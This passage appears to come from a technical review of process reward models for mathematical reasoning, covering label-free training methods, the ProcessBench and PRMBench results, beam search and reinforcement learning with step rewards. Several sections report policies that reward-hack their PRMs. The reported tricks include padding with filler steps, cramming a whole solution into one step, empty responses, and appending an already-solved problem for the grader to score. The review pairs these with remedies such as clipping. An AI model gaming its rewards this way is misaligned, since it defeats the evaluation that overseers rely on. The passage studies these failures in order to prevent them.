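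Jia and colleagues also compare progress and value, the two rewards that developers estimate from completions. Total progress is safe to maximise whichever fixed policy defines it, but maximising total value can produce a suboptimal policy. In a problem they construct, that policy falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum possible reward. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' preference for progress and is also a reason for the implicit PRM to reward the change in q_t instead of q_t itself.

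### A few step labels and many outcomes

If outcomes say little about where an error lies, a modest number of step labels might supply what is missing. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of outcome labels. Their PRM tracks the probability p_t that the reasoning is sound after step t. For each step it predicts a break probability a_t, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability c_t, that it fixes unsound reasoning. Then

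$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - a_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,c_t$$

with p_0 = 1. Suppose the reasoning is sound with probability 0.97 before a slip that has a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of repairing anything. The probability falls to about 0.10. If the next step has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of breaking anything, it rises again to about 0.82.

Step labels train p_t wherever they exist, and an outcome label trains p_t at the last step. Because the last value depends on every earlier break and repair, the outcome label also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. This matters most for repairs, since PRM800K's labels stop at the first error and contain almost no examples of them.

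The table compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter PRM. The two search columns show accuracy, and the last column shows the accuracy of a policy trained using the PRM.

| Labels used | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 0.583 | 59.8% |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 0.562 | 61.6% |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 0.658 | 65.4% |

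For best-of-N selection, outcome labels alone were almost enough. Step labels mattered much more for finding errors, where combining the two worked far better than using either alone. Preventing the outcome from adjusting the earlier steps lowered beam-search accuracy by 6.7 points, so the link between steps contributes some of the accuracy. Removing repairs reduced accuracy by 3.3 points.

In the training experiment, Gan and colleagues used the PRM only when every response to a prompt failed, when GRPO has no signal. GRPO alone reached 63.0%, and adding the combined PRM raised this by 2.4 points. The versions with only one kind of label made the policy worse than using no PRM. The method still relies on a language model judge, which filtered doubtful examples out of the outcome data.

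### Judges that write out their checks

A judge can replace the answer key altogether. Many recent PRMs, including ThinkPRM and GenPRM (both 2025), are generative, meaning they write out a check of each step before giving a verdict instead of outputting a score directly. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that ThinkPRM matched or exceeded direct-scoring PRMs trained on many more step labels. One likely reason is that a language model has already learned a good deal about checking mathematics, so it has less to learn from the labels. But such methods still use human labels or known answers to produce the checks they train on.

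ScalePRM replaces step labels and answer keys with repeated checking. Rahman and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, then had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, they then picked one written check that matched the majority on every step, which gave them about 63,000 examples for training a 14-billion-parameter generative PRM.

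Training on single checks gave an F1 score of 0.639 on ProcessBench, and training on majority verdicts raised it to 0.675. Showing the checker the correct answer instead of using a vote gave 0.664. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer biased the checker, which passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't. Voting also helped when the checker was no larger than the model trained on its verdicts, raising the score from 0.618 to 0.651 with a 14-billion-parameter checker.

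They also labelled 788 steps by hand. Single checks agreed with these labels 76% of the time, and majority votes agreed 89% of the time. If each check were right 76% of the time on every step and the mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 99% of the time. Many mistakes must therefore recur across checks, and adding more votes cannot remove those.

The trained PRM then served as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Training with a version of the PRM that explains each verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on answer matching. The PRM's reward used no answers, but the result is little evidence about step rewards, because the policy received only the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution. The PRM was also larger than the policy and had learned from an even larger model, so it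 may have passed on knowledge that an answer key does not contain.

Rahman and colleagues tested rewards for individual steps on three of the benchmarks. The best version cancelled the update for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. It reached 44.0%, against 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for answer matching. Other versions led to reward hacking. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the method divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step. Even the final verdict needed strict format rules. Without them, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the PRM graded that problem instead.

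Rewarding the policy for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers worked less well than using a trained PRM. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, as the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Learning from a model's own predictions

Gadetsky and colleagues go further and use no labels, no answers and no written checks. Their unsupervised PRM, or uPRM, learns from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the symbols "+" and "−" after each step. To test whether the first error is at step j, they mark the earlier steps "+" and step j "−", and compute

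$$S(j) = \log p^-_j + \sum_{t<j} \log p^+_t$$

where p⁺_t and p⁻_j are the model's probabilities for those marks. If the guess is that no step is wrong, every step gets a "+" and the first term drops out.

Suppose the model's probabilities for "+" after the five lines of the fraction problem are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 (invented figures). Placing the error at line 4 scores log(0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about −0.49. Declaring the solution correct scores log(0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5), or about −2.56. An error at line 4 is therefore much more likely under the model than a correct solution.

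The method's new element is scoring about 13 solutions together in one long text. Scoring them one at a time would make it an ordinary judge that gives its verdict without writing anything. In the combined text, the guessed marks on earlier solutions act as worked examples for later ones, and a set of guesses scores well if the marks make sense together. However, a set can also score well if every solution is marked as having an error at its first step, or every solution is marked as having no error, because the repeated pattern leads the model to give the next identical mark a high probability whatever the solutions contain.

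To counter this, Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when too many guesses fall at these two extremes:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{n \in E} W_n - 0.75 \sum_{n=1}^{N} W_n\Big), \qquad W_n = 1 + \log\sqrt{T_n + 1}$$

Here E is the set of solutions with an extreme guess, N is the number of solutions, and T_n is the number of steps in solution n. They divide the penalty by N before subtracting it from the average score. For 13 solutions of equal length, the penalty begins when ten have extreme guesses. They describe it as a weak safeguard, and varying its threshold made no significant difference. But the penalty relies on a fair share of solutions having an error after the first step. If most solutions in a batch are correct, the right guesses would incur the penalty.

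Trying every combination of guesses would take too long, so a PRM built on the same language model learns to propose error positions that score well together. An added term rewards varied guesses, since without it the PRM can settle on one set too early. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same solutions. Once trained, uPRM scores each solution separately.

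On ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 scores were 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than those of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judging solutions one at a time. The abstract's figure of up to 15 points refers to accuracy on the faulty solutions in the hardest set, which rose from 19% to 34%. That baseline is weak because it marks solutions without any reasoning. When Sun and colleagues used the same model as a critic with majority voting, it scored higher than uPRM on all four parts of ProcessBench, averaging 0.522 against 0.484. uPRM takes less compute to run, but it apparently does not capture everything the base model can work out.

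uPRM's advantage in selecting answers was largest for a very weak policy. When it guided a tree search with 256 solutions per problem from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 6.9 points higher than with majority voting. The advantage shrank for larger policies. In a best-of-8 test with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, uPRM averaged 60.1% and nine supervised or outcome-trained PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

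Gadetsky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three policies with each reward source, giving each response roughly the score of its worst step. The table shows accuracy averaged over three test sets.

| Policy | Answer matching | Supervised PRM | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed | 48.6% |

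The supervised PRM had the same design and was trained on the same solutions, but with PRM800K's human labels. Policies trained with it soon exploited the high scores it gave to empty responses. Its one result in the table comes from a policy saved before that happened. The two mathematics policies trained with uPRM finished without any such failure. Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited uPRM by writing one correct opening step and stopping, and its 48.6% also comes from an earlier saved policy.

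To find the cause, they trained another PRM with ordinary supervision on labels from uPRM. The policy no longer wrote empty responses, but it still hacked the reward by putting an entire solution into one step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend mostly on the pattern of labels and less on how the PRM learned from them. It is still unexplained why less accurate labels are harder to exploit.

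The word "unsupervised" also needs qualification. The training solutions came from PRM800K, where an answer key was used to select convincing wrong solutions, and that selection suits the assumption behind the penalty. More importantly, the base model is the only source of information about correctness, so joint scoring cannot correct it where it has little relevant knowledge or consistently makes the same mistake.

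### Requirements compared

Removing the answer key makes a method depend more on what a language model has already learned. Mathematics is convenient for testing such methods because researchers can still use known answers to check whether the rewards work. ScalePRM and uPRM need no answer key for training, but both have been evaluated only on mathematics, so it is unclear how well either would work where nobody can check the final answer.

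| Method | Step labels | Answer key | Judge | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreePRM | None | Yes | None | Mathematics |
| Implicit PRM | None | Yes, or preferences between responses | None | Mathematics, translation |
| PRIME | None | Yes, throughout policy training | None | Mathematics, code |
| Reasoning State Propagation | A fifth of PRM800K | Yes | Filters the outcome data | Mathematics |
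| ScalePRM | None | None | 16 written checks per solution | Mathematics |
| uPRM | None | None | The base model's own probabilities | Mathematics |

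## Testing a process reward model and selecting answers with it

Researchers test a PRM either directly, by comparing its scores for individual steps with expert labels, or indirectly, by checking whether it helps a policy reach more correct answers. A PRM can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first released in December 2024, is a widely used direct test. A model reads a problem and a step-by-step solution, then identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. The test has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions.

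One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts a full turn to get 208°. Its third step then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so it ends with n = 28 instead of 152. A model gets credit only if it marks the third step as the error, and gets none if it rejects the solution but marks the fourth.

To build ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions' original line breaks, which were very uneven, and had a language model divide each solution into logically complete steps. Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, with a reference solution to consult. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly always because no three experts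 agreed. ProcessBench therefore tests models on errors that experts can agree on, and it probably omits some of the hardest cases.

The experts also found many errors that can't be found by checking only the final answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

The score combines two accuracies. Let a_f be the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error, and a_c the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

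$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c}$$

Suppose a test has six faulty solutions and four correct ones. A model that calls every solution correct is right on four of the ten, but its accuracy on the faulty solutions, a_f, is 0, so its F1 score is 0. A model that finds three of the six errors and accepts three of the four correct solutions has accuracies of 0.50 and 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.60. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came close to the first case on GSM8K. It accepted every correct solution but found only 15.5% of the errors, so its F1 score was 0.268, while the ordinary average of its two accuracies was 0.578.

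A PRM outputs scores, so researchers need a threshold to turn them into a verdict. Gan and colleagues report the first step after which the estimated probability of sound reasoning is below 0.5. For two PRMs with a different kind of score, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part. A poorly chosen threshold lowers the F1 score but doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the answers rank.

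Guessing the first error from position alone gives a useful minimum for a_f. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the best such guess found 19 to 23% of first errors on three of the four parts. Two small language models found between 32% and 52%. The position-only guesses had the advantage that every solution was known to be faulty, but an accuracy near 20% is still little evidence of skill.

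### ProcessBench results

In the original tests, PRMs did worse than the best general-purpose language models that Zheng and colleagues asked to check each solution. The PRMs trained on automatic labels also lost the most accuracy on olympiad problems. The first five rows of the table come from those tests, the GPRM row comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), and the last three rows come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

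| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | PRM | 0.479 | 0.295 | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.315 |
| Trained on PRM800K, 7B | PRM | 0.682 | 0.626 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 0.792 | 0.636 | 0.514 | 0.535 | 0.619 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 0.880 | 0.787 | 0.578 | 0.613 | 0.715 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 0.932 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.879 |
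| GPRM, 14B | Generative PRM | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.758 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | Judge | 0.853 | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.793 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Judge | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.691 | 0.794 |
| TIPS, 4B | Generative PRM | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.800 | 0.852 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, still has the highest score here. TIPS scores highest among trained PRMs. Fan and colleagues trained it from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels only. The model writes out its checks, labels each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward depends only on this final prediction, but GRPO applies the same advantage to all the generated text, including the checks and step labels. Training raised its F1 score from 0.603 to 0.852.

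Fan and colleagues propose that careful checking leads to better predictions, so rewarding the predictions also reinforces the checking. In a test with a related model, training raised the F1 score by 0.139 when the model wrote out its reasoning and by only 0.007 when it gave the labels directly. But as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, it became better at predicting outcomes while its F1 score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the errors in them. The gain was also smaller for agents, with the same reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error on AgentProcessBench rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent's run can fail because a needed action is missing, even if no action it took was clearly wrong.

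Training made the reasoning model better at finding errors but barely improved its answer selection. Averaged over five test sets, it chose a correct answer from eight solutions 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterwards. Majority voting scored 67.8%, and at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 78.1% of problems. The model may often have solved the problem itself and compared answers, which would let it choose well without locating the mistakes in the solutions.

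A high ProcessBench score shows that a model can find the first error in a conventional mathematics solution. The benchmark's solutions average five to nine steps and were generated by models from 2024 or earlier, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can do the same in long reasoning with false starts and corrections.

### Which errors a PRM misses

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs on separate types of error. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular type of error. For one category without errors, they collected several correct solutions to the same problem. The test has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged over 92% of the changes correct, so a few percent of the labels may be wrong.

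PRMBench scores every step, not only the first error. Its score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. Random guessing gets 50. The table compares people, the best open PRM in the original study, and GPRM.

| Group | What the model must recognise | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPRM, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 69.5 |
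| Simplicity | Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| Soundness | A statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 |
| Soundness | Steps that contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Soundness | A rule that does not apply in this domain | 81.3 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Soundness | A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
| Sensitivity | A missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
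| Sensitivity | A subtle change that looks right | 82.1 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Sensitivity | Different correct solutions | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| All | | 83.8 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

The near-chance result on redundant steps partly reflects a difference in definitions. PRM800K's labellers marked correct but unhelpful steps as neutral, and developers usually train PRMs to accept them, whereas this test counts them as errors. Failing to detect missing conditions is a clearer weakness, because a solution that omits a necessary condition can be invalid.

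The near-perfect scores on correct solutions also overstate how good the PRMs are, because many of them accept almost everything. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves PRMs trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison because the benchmark's solutions come from that dataset. GPRM used hard examples from PRM800K in its second stage of training, but this probably explains little of its lead. The 4-billion-parameter version already scored 72.9 after the first stage, which used other data, and 73.9 after the second. The first stage may have helped because its training solutions, like the benchmark's, contained deliberately inserted errors.

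Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model. The PRMs' PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, but their average selection accuracy on MATH and OlympiadBench ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score and the second-best selection accuracy. The correlation is imprecise because there were only seven PRMs and their selection accuracies were so close, but PRMBench scores did not predict which of them would choose the best answers.

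### Turning step scores into one score

Researchers usually combine a solution's step scores by taking the product, the minimum or the last score, though some use the mean. These methods can rank the same solutions differently. The last row uses the invented scores from the fraction problem, where the fourth line contains the error.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
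| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Four steps at 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One step at 0.60, then nine at 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ten steps at 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks a solution with four steps at 0.90 above one with ten steps at 0.95. This is reasonable if each score is an accurate probability that the step is correct given correct earlier steps, because ten 5% risks give a 40% chance of at least one error. But if the PRM never scores even an obvious step above 0.95, the product penalises a policy for writing out its working.

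Taking the minimum avoids this penalty and ranks the ten-step solution higher. It assumes that one bad step makes a solution wrong, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also assumes in order to learn from outcome labels. This assumption fails when a solution corrects its mistake or reaches the right answer despite it. The minimum also ignores how many steps are doubtful, so it ranks a solution with ten steps at 0.65 above one whose only doubtful step scores lower.

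The last step's score suits PRMs trained on completions, because they predict whether a solution will succeed. If a PRM scores each step separately, the last score can miss an earlier error. The mean can also hide an error. It is 0.68 for the faulty fraction solution, and a policy could raise it further by adding trivial steps. Fan and colleagues use the mean only after removing solutions that their model predicts are wrong.

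A best-of-N result measures a PRM together with a combining rule, a policy and a value of N. It shows whether that combination finds more correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the steps leading to those answers are sound.

### Searching while the solution is being written

Beam search applies the PRM after every step rather than only to finished solutions. This can save the computation that best-of-N would use to complete solutions with an early mistake.

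Suppose every solution has ten steps. Best-of-16 generates 160 steps. Beam search that keeps four partial solutions and tries four next steps for each generates 16 steps per round, or 160 over ten rounds. Suppose also that each new step is correct 80% of the time and that the policy never recovers from a wrong one. At least one of 16 independent solutions is then correct 84% of the time. Beam search with a perfect PRM would almost always succeed, because it needs only one correct step among the 16 in each round.

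Real PRMs make mistakes, and beam search is more exposed to them because it uses the PRM in every round. If there is a 5% chance in each round that the PRM keeps only wrong partial solutions, beam search succeeds about 60% of the time over ten rounds (0.95¹⁰). Best-of-16 would then do better, provided the PRM usually ranks a correct finished solution first. On a harder problem, where each step is correct only half the time, the 16 independent solutions include a correct one just 1.6% of the time, while beam search still succeeds about 60% of the time. With equal compute, beam search therefore has the advantage when complete correct solutions are rare and the PRM is reliable on partial ones.

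When Gan and colleagues changed the PRM's training labels, beam-search accuracy changed by up to 12.5 points but best-of-N accuracy by only 2.4, so beam search depended much more on the PRM's quality. Setlur and colleagues' comparison of beam search with best-of-N is less informative here because the two methods used different reward models.

A larger search budget can make the problem worse. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a known failure in which a wider search reaches partial solutions unlike the PRM's training data, and the PRM mistakenly gives some of them high scores. The paper trains a second model to predict when the PRM is unreliable and uses it to decide where to allocate computation. Gadetsky and colleagues used another precaution in their experiments, diverse verifier tree search, which runs several separate beam searches so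 that one misleading score can't eliminate every correct solution.

### Reasoning models as the policy

PRM guidance seems to help reasoning models much less than standard ones. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested it on four standard mathematics models and three reasoning models, which write long exploratory reasoning before they answer. At each step, the model being tested generated five continuations, each running to the next double line break, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM selected one. The table compares the accuracy of a single unguided answer with the accuracy of the guided answer.

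| Policy | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
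| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Guidance raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons using standard models but lowered it by 0.7 to 4.6 points in eight of the nine using reasoning models. The exception was a 17.5-point gain for the DeepSeek model on OlympiadBench, the largest in the table, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that guidance gave reasoning models no benefit. Sometimes there was little room for improvement: Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH-500 problems with one attempt, and at least one of four attempts succeeded on only 75%. The gains for standard models also need to be compared with a stronger baseline, such as a majority vote over five complete solutions, which would take roughly as much compute as generating five candidates per step.

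Dontsov and colleagues think the PRM reacts to the style of reasoning models' text instead of its mathematics. They tried to predict the PRM's scores from the activity in each of its layers. For steps written by reasoning models, a simple linear predictor explained more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. For ordinary solutions, it explained almost none in the early layers. The scores for reasoning models' steps may therefore depend on superficial features that the PRM detects early in its processing.

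They then separated the activity in a middle layer into 32,768 features and found 50 that were consistently more active on reasoning models' text. Forty of these responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details. The researchers selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The analysis does not show that those features determine the PRM's scores.

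DeepSeekMath had also gone through reinforcement learning, but without a separate thinking phase, and it benefited from guidance. The cause may therefore be the long exploratory style more than reinforcement learning itself. Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence concerns one PRM.

In the experiment by Song and colleagues, seven PRMs were used to choose among a reasoning model's finished solutions. All seven beat majority voting, which averaged only 56.1%, by at least 16 points. PRMs with near-chance PRMBench scores beat it by almost as much as the others, which suggests that the vote was unusually poor, not that the PRMs were unusually good. Also, because the PRMs scored finished solutions, a low score for a false start could not stop the policy from correcting it.

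Training on long reasoning may solve part of the problem. The PRM by Yang and colleagues, which learned to accept corrections, selected better answers on MATH-500 than earlier PRMs. GPRM instead judges each step using the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps. In one analysis by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, showing the model the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it mislocated the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that looked wrong until later reasoning used them.

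GPRM also gave a reported gain of 5.6 points when it guided a step-by-step search with eight candidates. Because GPRM requires later steps to score a step, the policy has to finish each candidate solution before GPRM can score its next step. For a ten-step solution, that means generating 440 steps instead of 80, unless the search can reuse some completions.

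## Training a model on per-step rewards

A PRM's mistakes do more harm in training than in selection. If the PRM overrates a certain kind of step, best-of-N selection goes wrong only when a sampled solution happens to contain one. In training, each update makes such steps more common in the next round, so even a few are enough to do harm.

The standard way to turn step scores into updates is to credit each step with its own score plus all the scores after it. For a solution with K steps and PRM scores r_1 to r_K, the credit for step t, called the return, is

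$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{K} r_i$$

The update for the tokens in step t is proportional to this return minus a baseline. The return includes the scores of later steps because a good step may make other good steps possible.

Summing per-step rewards lets a model increase its total reward by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose a PRM scores the steps of a three-step solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a sum of 2.0. Adding five filler steps that each score 0.95, such as restatements of known facts, raises the sum to 6.75, though the solution is no better. The mean also rises, from 0.67 to 0.84, but the minimum stays at 0.3.

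Developers often mix step scores with an outcome reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the weighted sum

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

to train a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with λ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Its process reward needs no PRM. A program compares the policy's calculations with those in the dataset's worked solution and returns the share that match. This is harder to fool than a learned model, but it gives no credit to a correct solution that takes another route.

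### Mixed results from a small model

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of PRM rewards with PPO. They first fine-tuned their policy, the general language model OPT-1.3B, on worked mathematics solutions. They trained their reward models, which had 300 million parameters, on PRM800K. The PRM predicted whether each step was correct, and the ORM predicted whether a solution contained any wrong step, so both relied on human step labels.

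The experiment combined the PRM's step scores into a single number, using their average, product, maximum or minimum, and gave that number as a reward at the last token. It therefore tested step labels as a source of rewards for whole solutions, not for individual steps.

The maximum worked best on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy by 33% relative to the starting policy. On MATH, every version of the PRM reward lowered accuracy, while the ORM raised it by about 18% in relative terms. These gains may amount to only a few more problems solved, because the policy was very weak. In two further runs, each trained on only one of the datasets, the policy solved between 0.5% and 2.6% of test problems. The GSM8K result is also odd because the maximum rewards a solution's best step and ignores its mistakes. If the PRM had helped by finding errors, the minimum should have done better.

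Math-Shepherd's experiments with larger policies showed clearer gains from step scores, but did not compare step scores with a direct check of the final answer.

### Rewards for filler steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested what a learned reward model added when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They trained their PRM on completion labels, using eight completions per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and added the PRM's scores at full weight.

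The table shows accuracy on MATH when the policy always takes the most likely next token and when it samples at random. The PRM row comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further after that.

| Reward | Likeliest token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Answer check | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6% | 27.1% |
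| Answer check and PRM | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answer check and PRM with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Answer check and PRM with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Answer check and PRM with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The ORM made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already establishes. The PRM made the policy worse. The policy's solutions grew longer and filled with short, pointless steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the opening steps scored above 0.9, while the last two, "Step ready" and "Step nothing", scored 0.12 and 0.13. Even those low scores raised the total because they were above zero. The whole response earned 146, so the 5 points for a correct answer were almost irrelevant.

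Normalising the PRM scores only delayed the problem. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also tested a fixed per-step penalty and a length correction on artificially padded solutions, but with either one, the reward could still favour padding.

Their two remedies limit how much a solution can earn from step scores. Clip subtracts a threshold η from every score and sets anything above zero to zero:

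$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Steps that score above η then get a reward of 0, and steps that score below it get a negative reward. With η = 0.7, the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0, 0 and −0.4, and adding filler steps that score 0.95 doesn't raise the total.

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

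The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check already covers it. When PPO adds up the rewards from any earlier step k onwards, the later scores cancel and only that step's own score, r_k, remains. The total for the example is therefore 0.9 with or without the five filler steps. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the total depends on the first step's score and so can differ between solutions. That score is at most 1, which is too small to outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

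With both remedies, adding the PRM no longer harmed training, but the gain over the answer check alone was only 0.9 points. Gao and colleagues report improvements on nearly every measure across six models, but the gains were small for those that already did well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose only from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH when it always chose the most likely token.

### Crediting the worst step

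*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to train on the sum of step scores. Developers often judge a solution by its lowest step score in best-of-N selection but add the scores up in training. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum for training too. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and every later step gets zero.

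They implement this by giving low scores much more weight before the usual addition:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become about 0.002, 0.005 and 0.297, for a total of 0.305. Adding the five filler steps raises the total only to 0.310.

In one training example, the policy had to rotate a complex number and wrote three sound planning steps followed by a faulty calculation. With summed rewards, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 before a baseline was subtracted, so the update made them more likely even though the solution failed. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving the problem. With PURE, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the largest reduction was at the first wrong step.

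Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared PRM rewards alone, answer matching alone, and PRM rewards with answer matching on a random tenth of the problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over five test sets, using the best saved version of each policy.

| Policy | Start | PRM only | Answers only | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
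| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates, even with some answers available. By the 80th update, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, the PRM versions needed about 30% as many updates as answer matching to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

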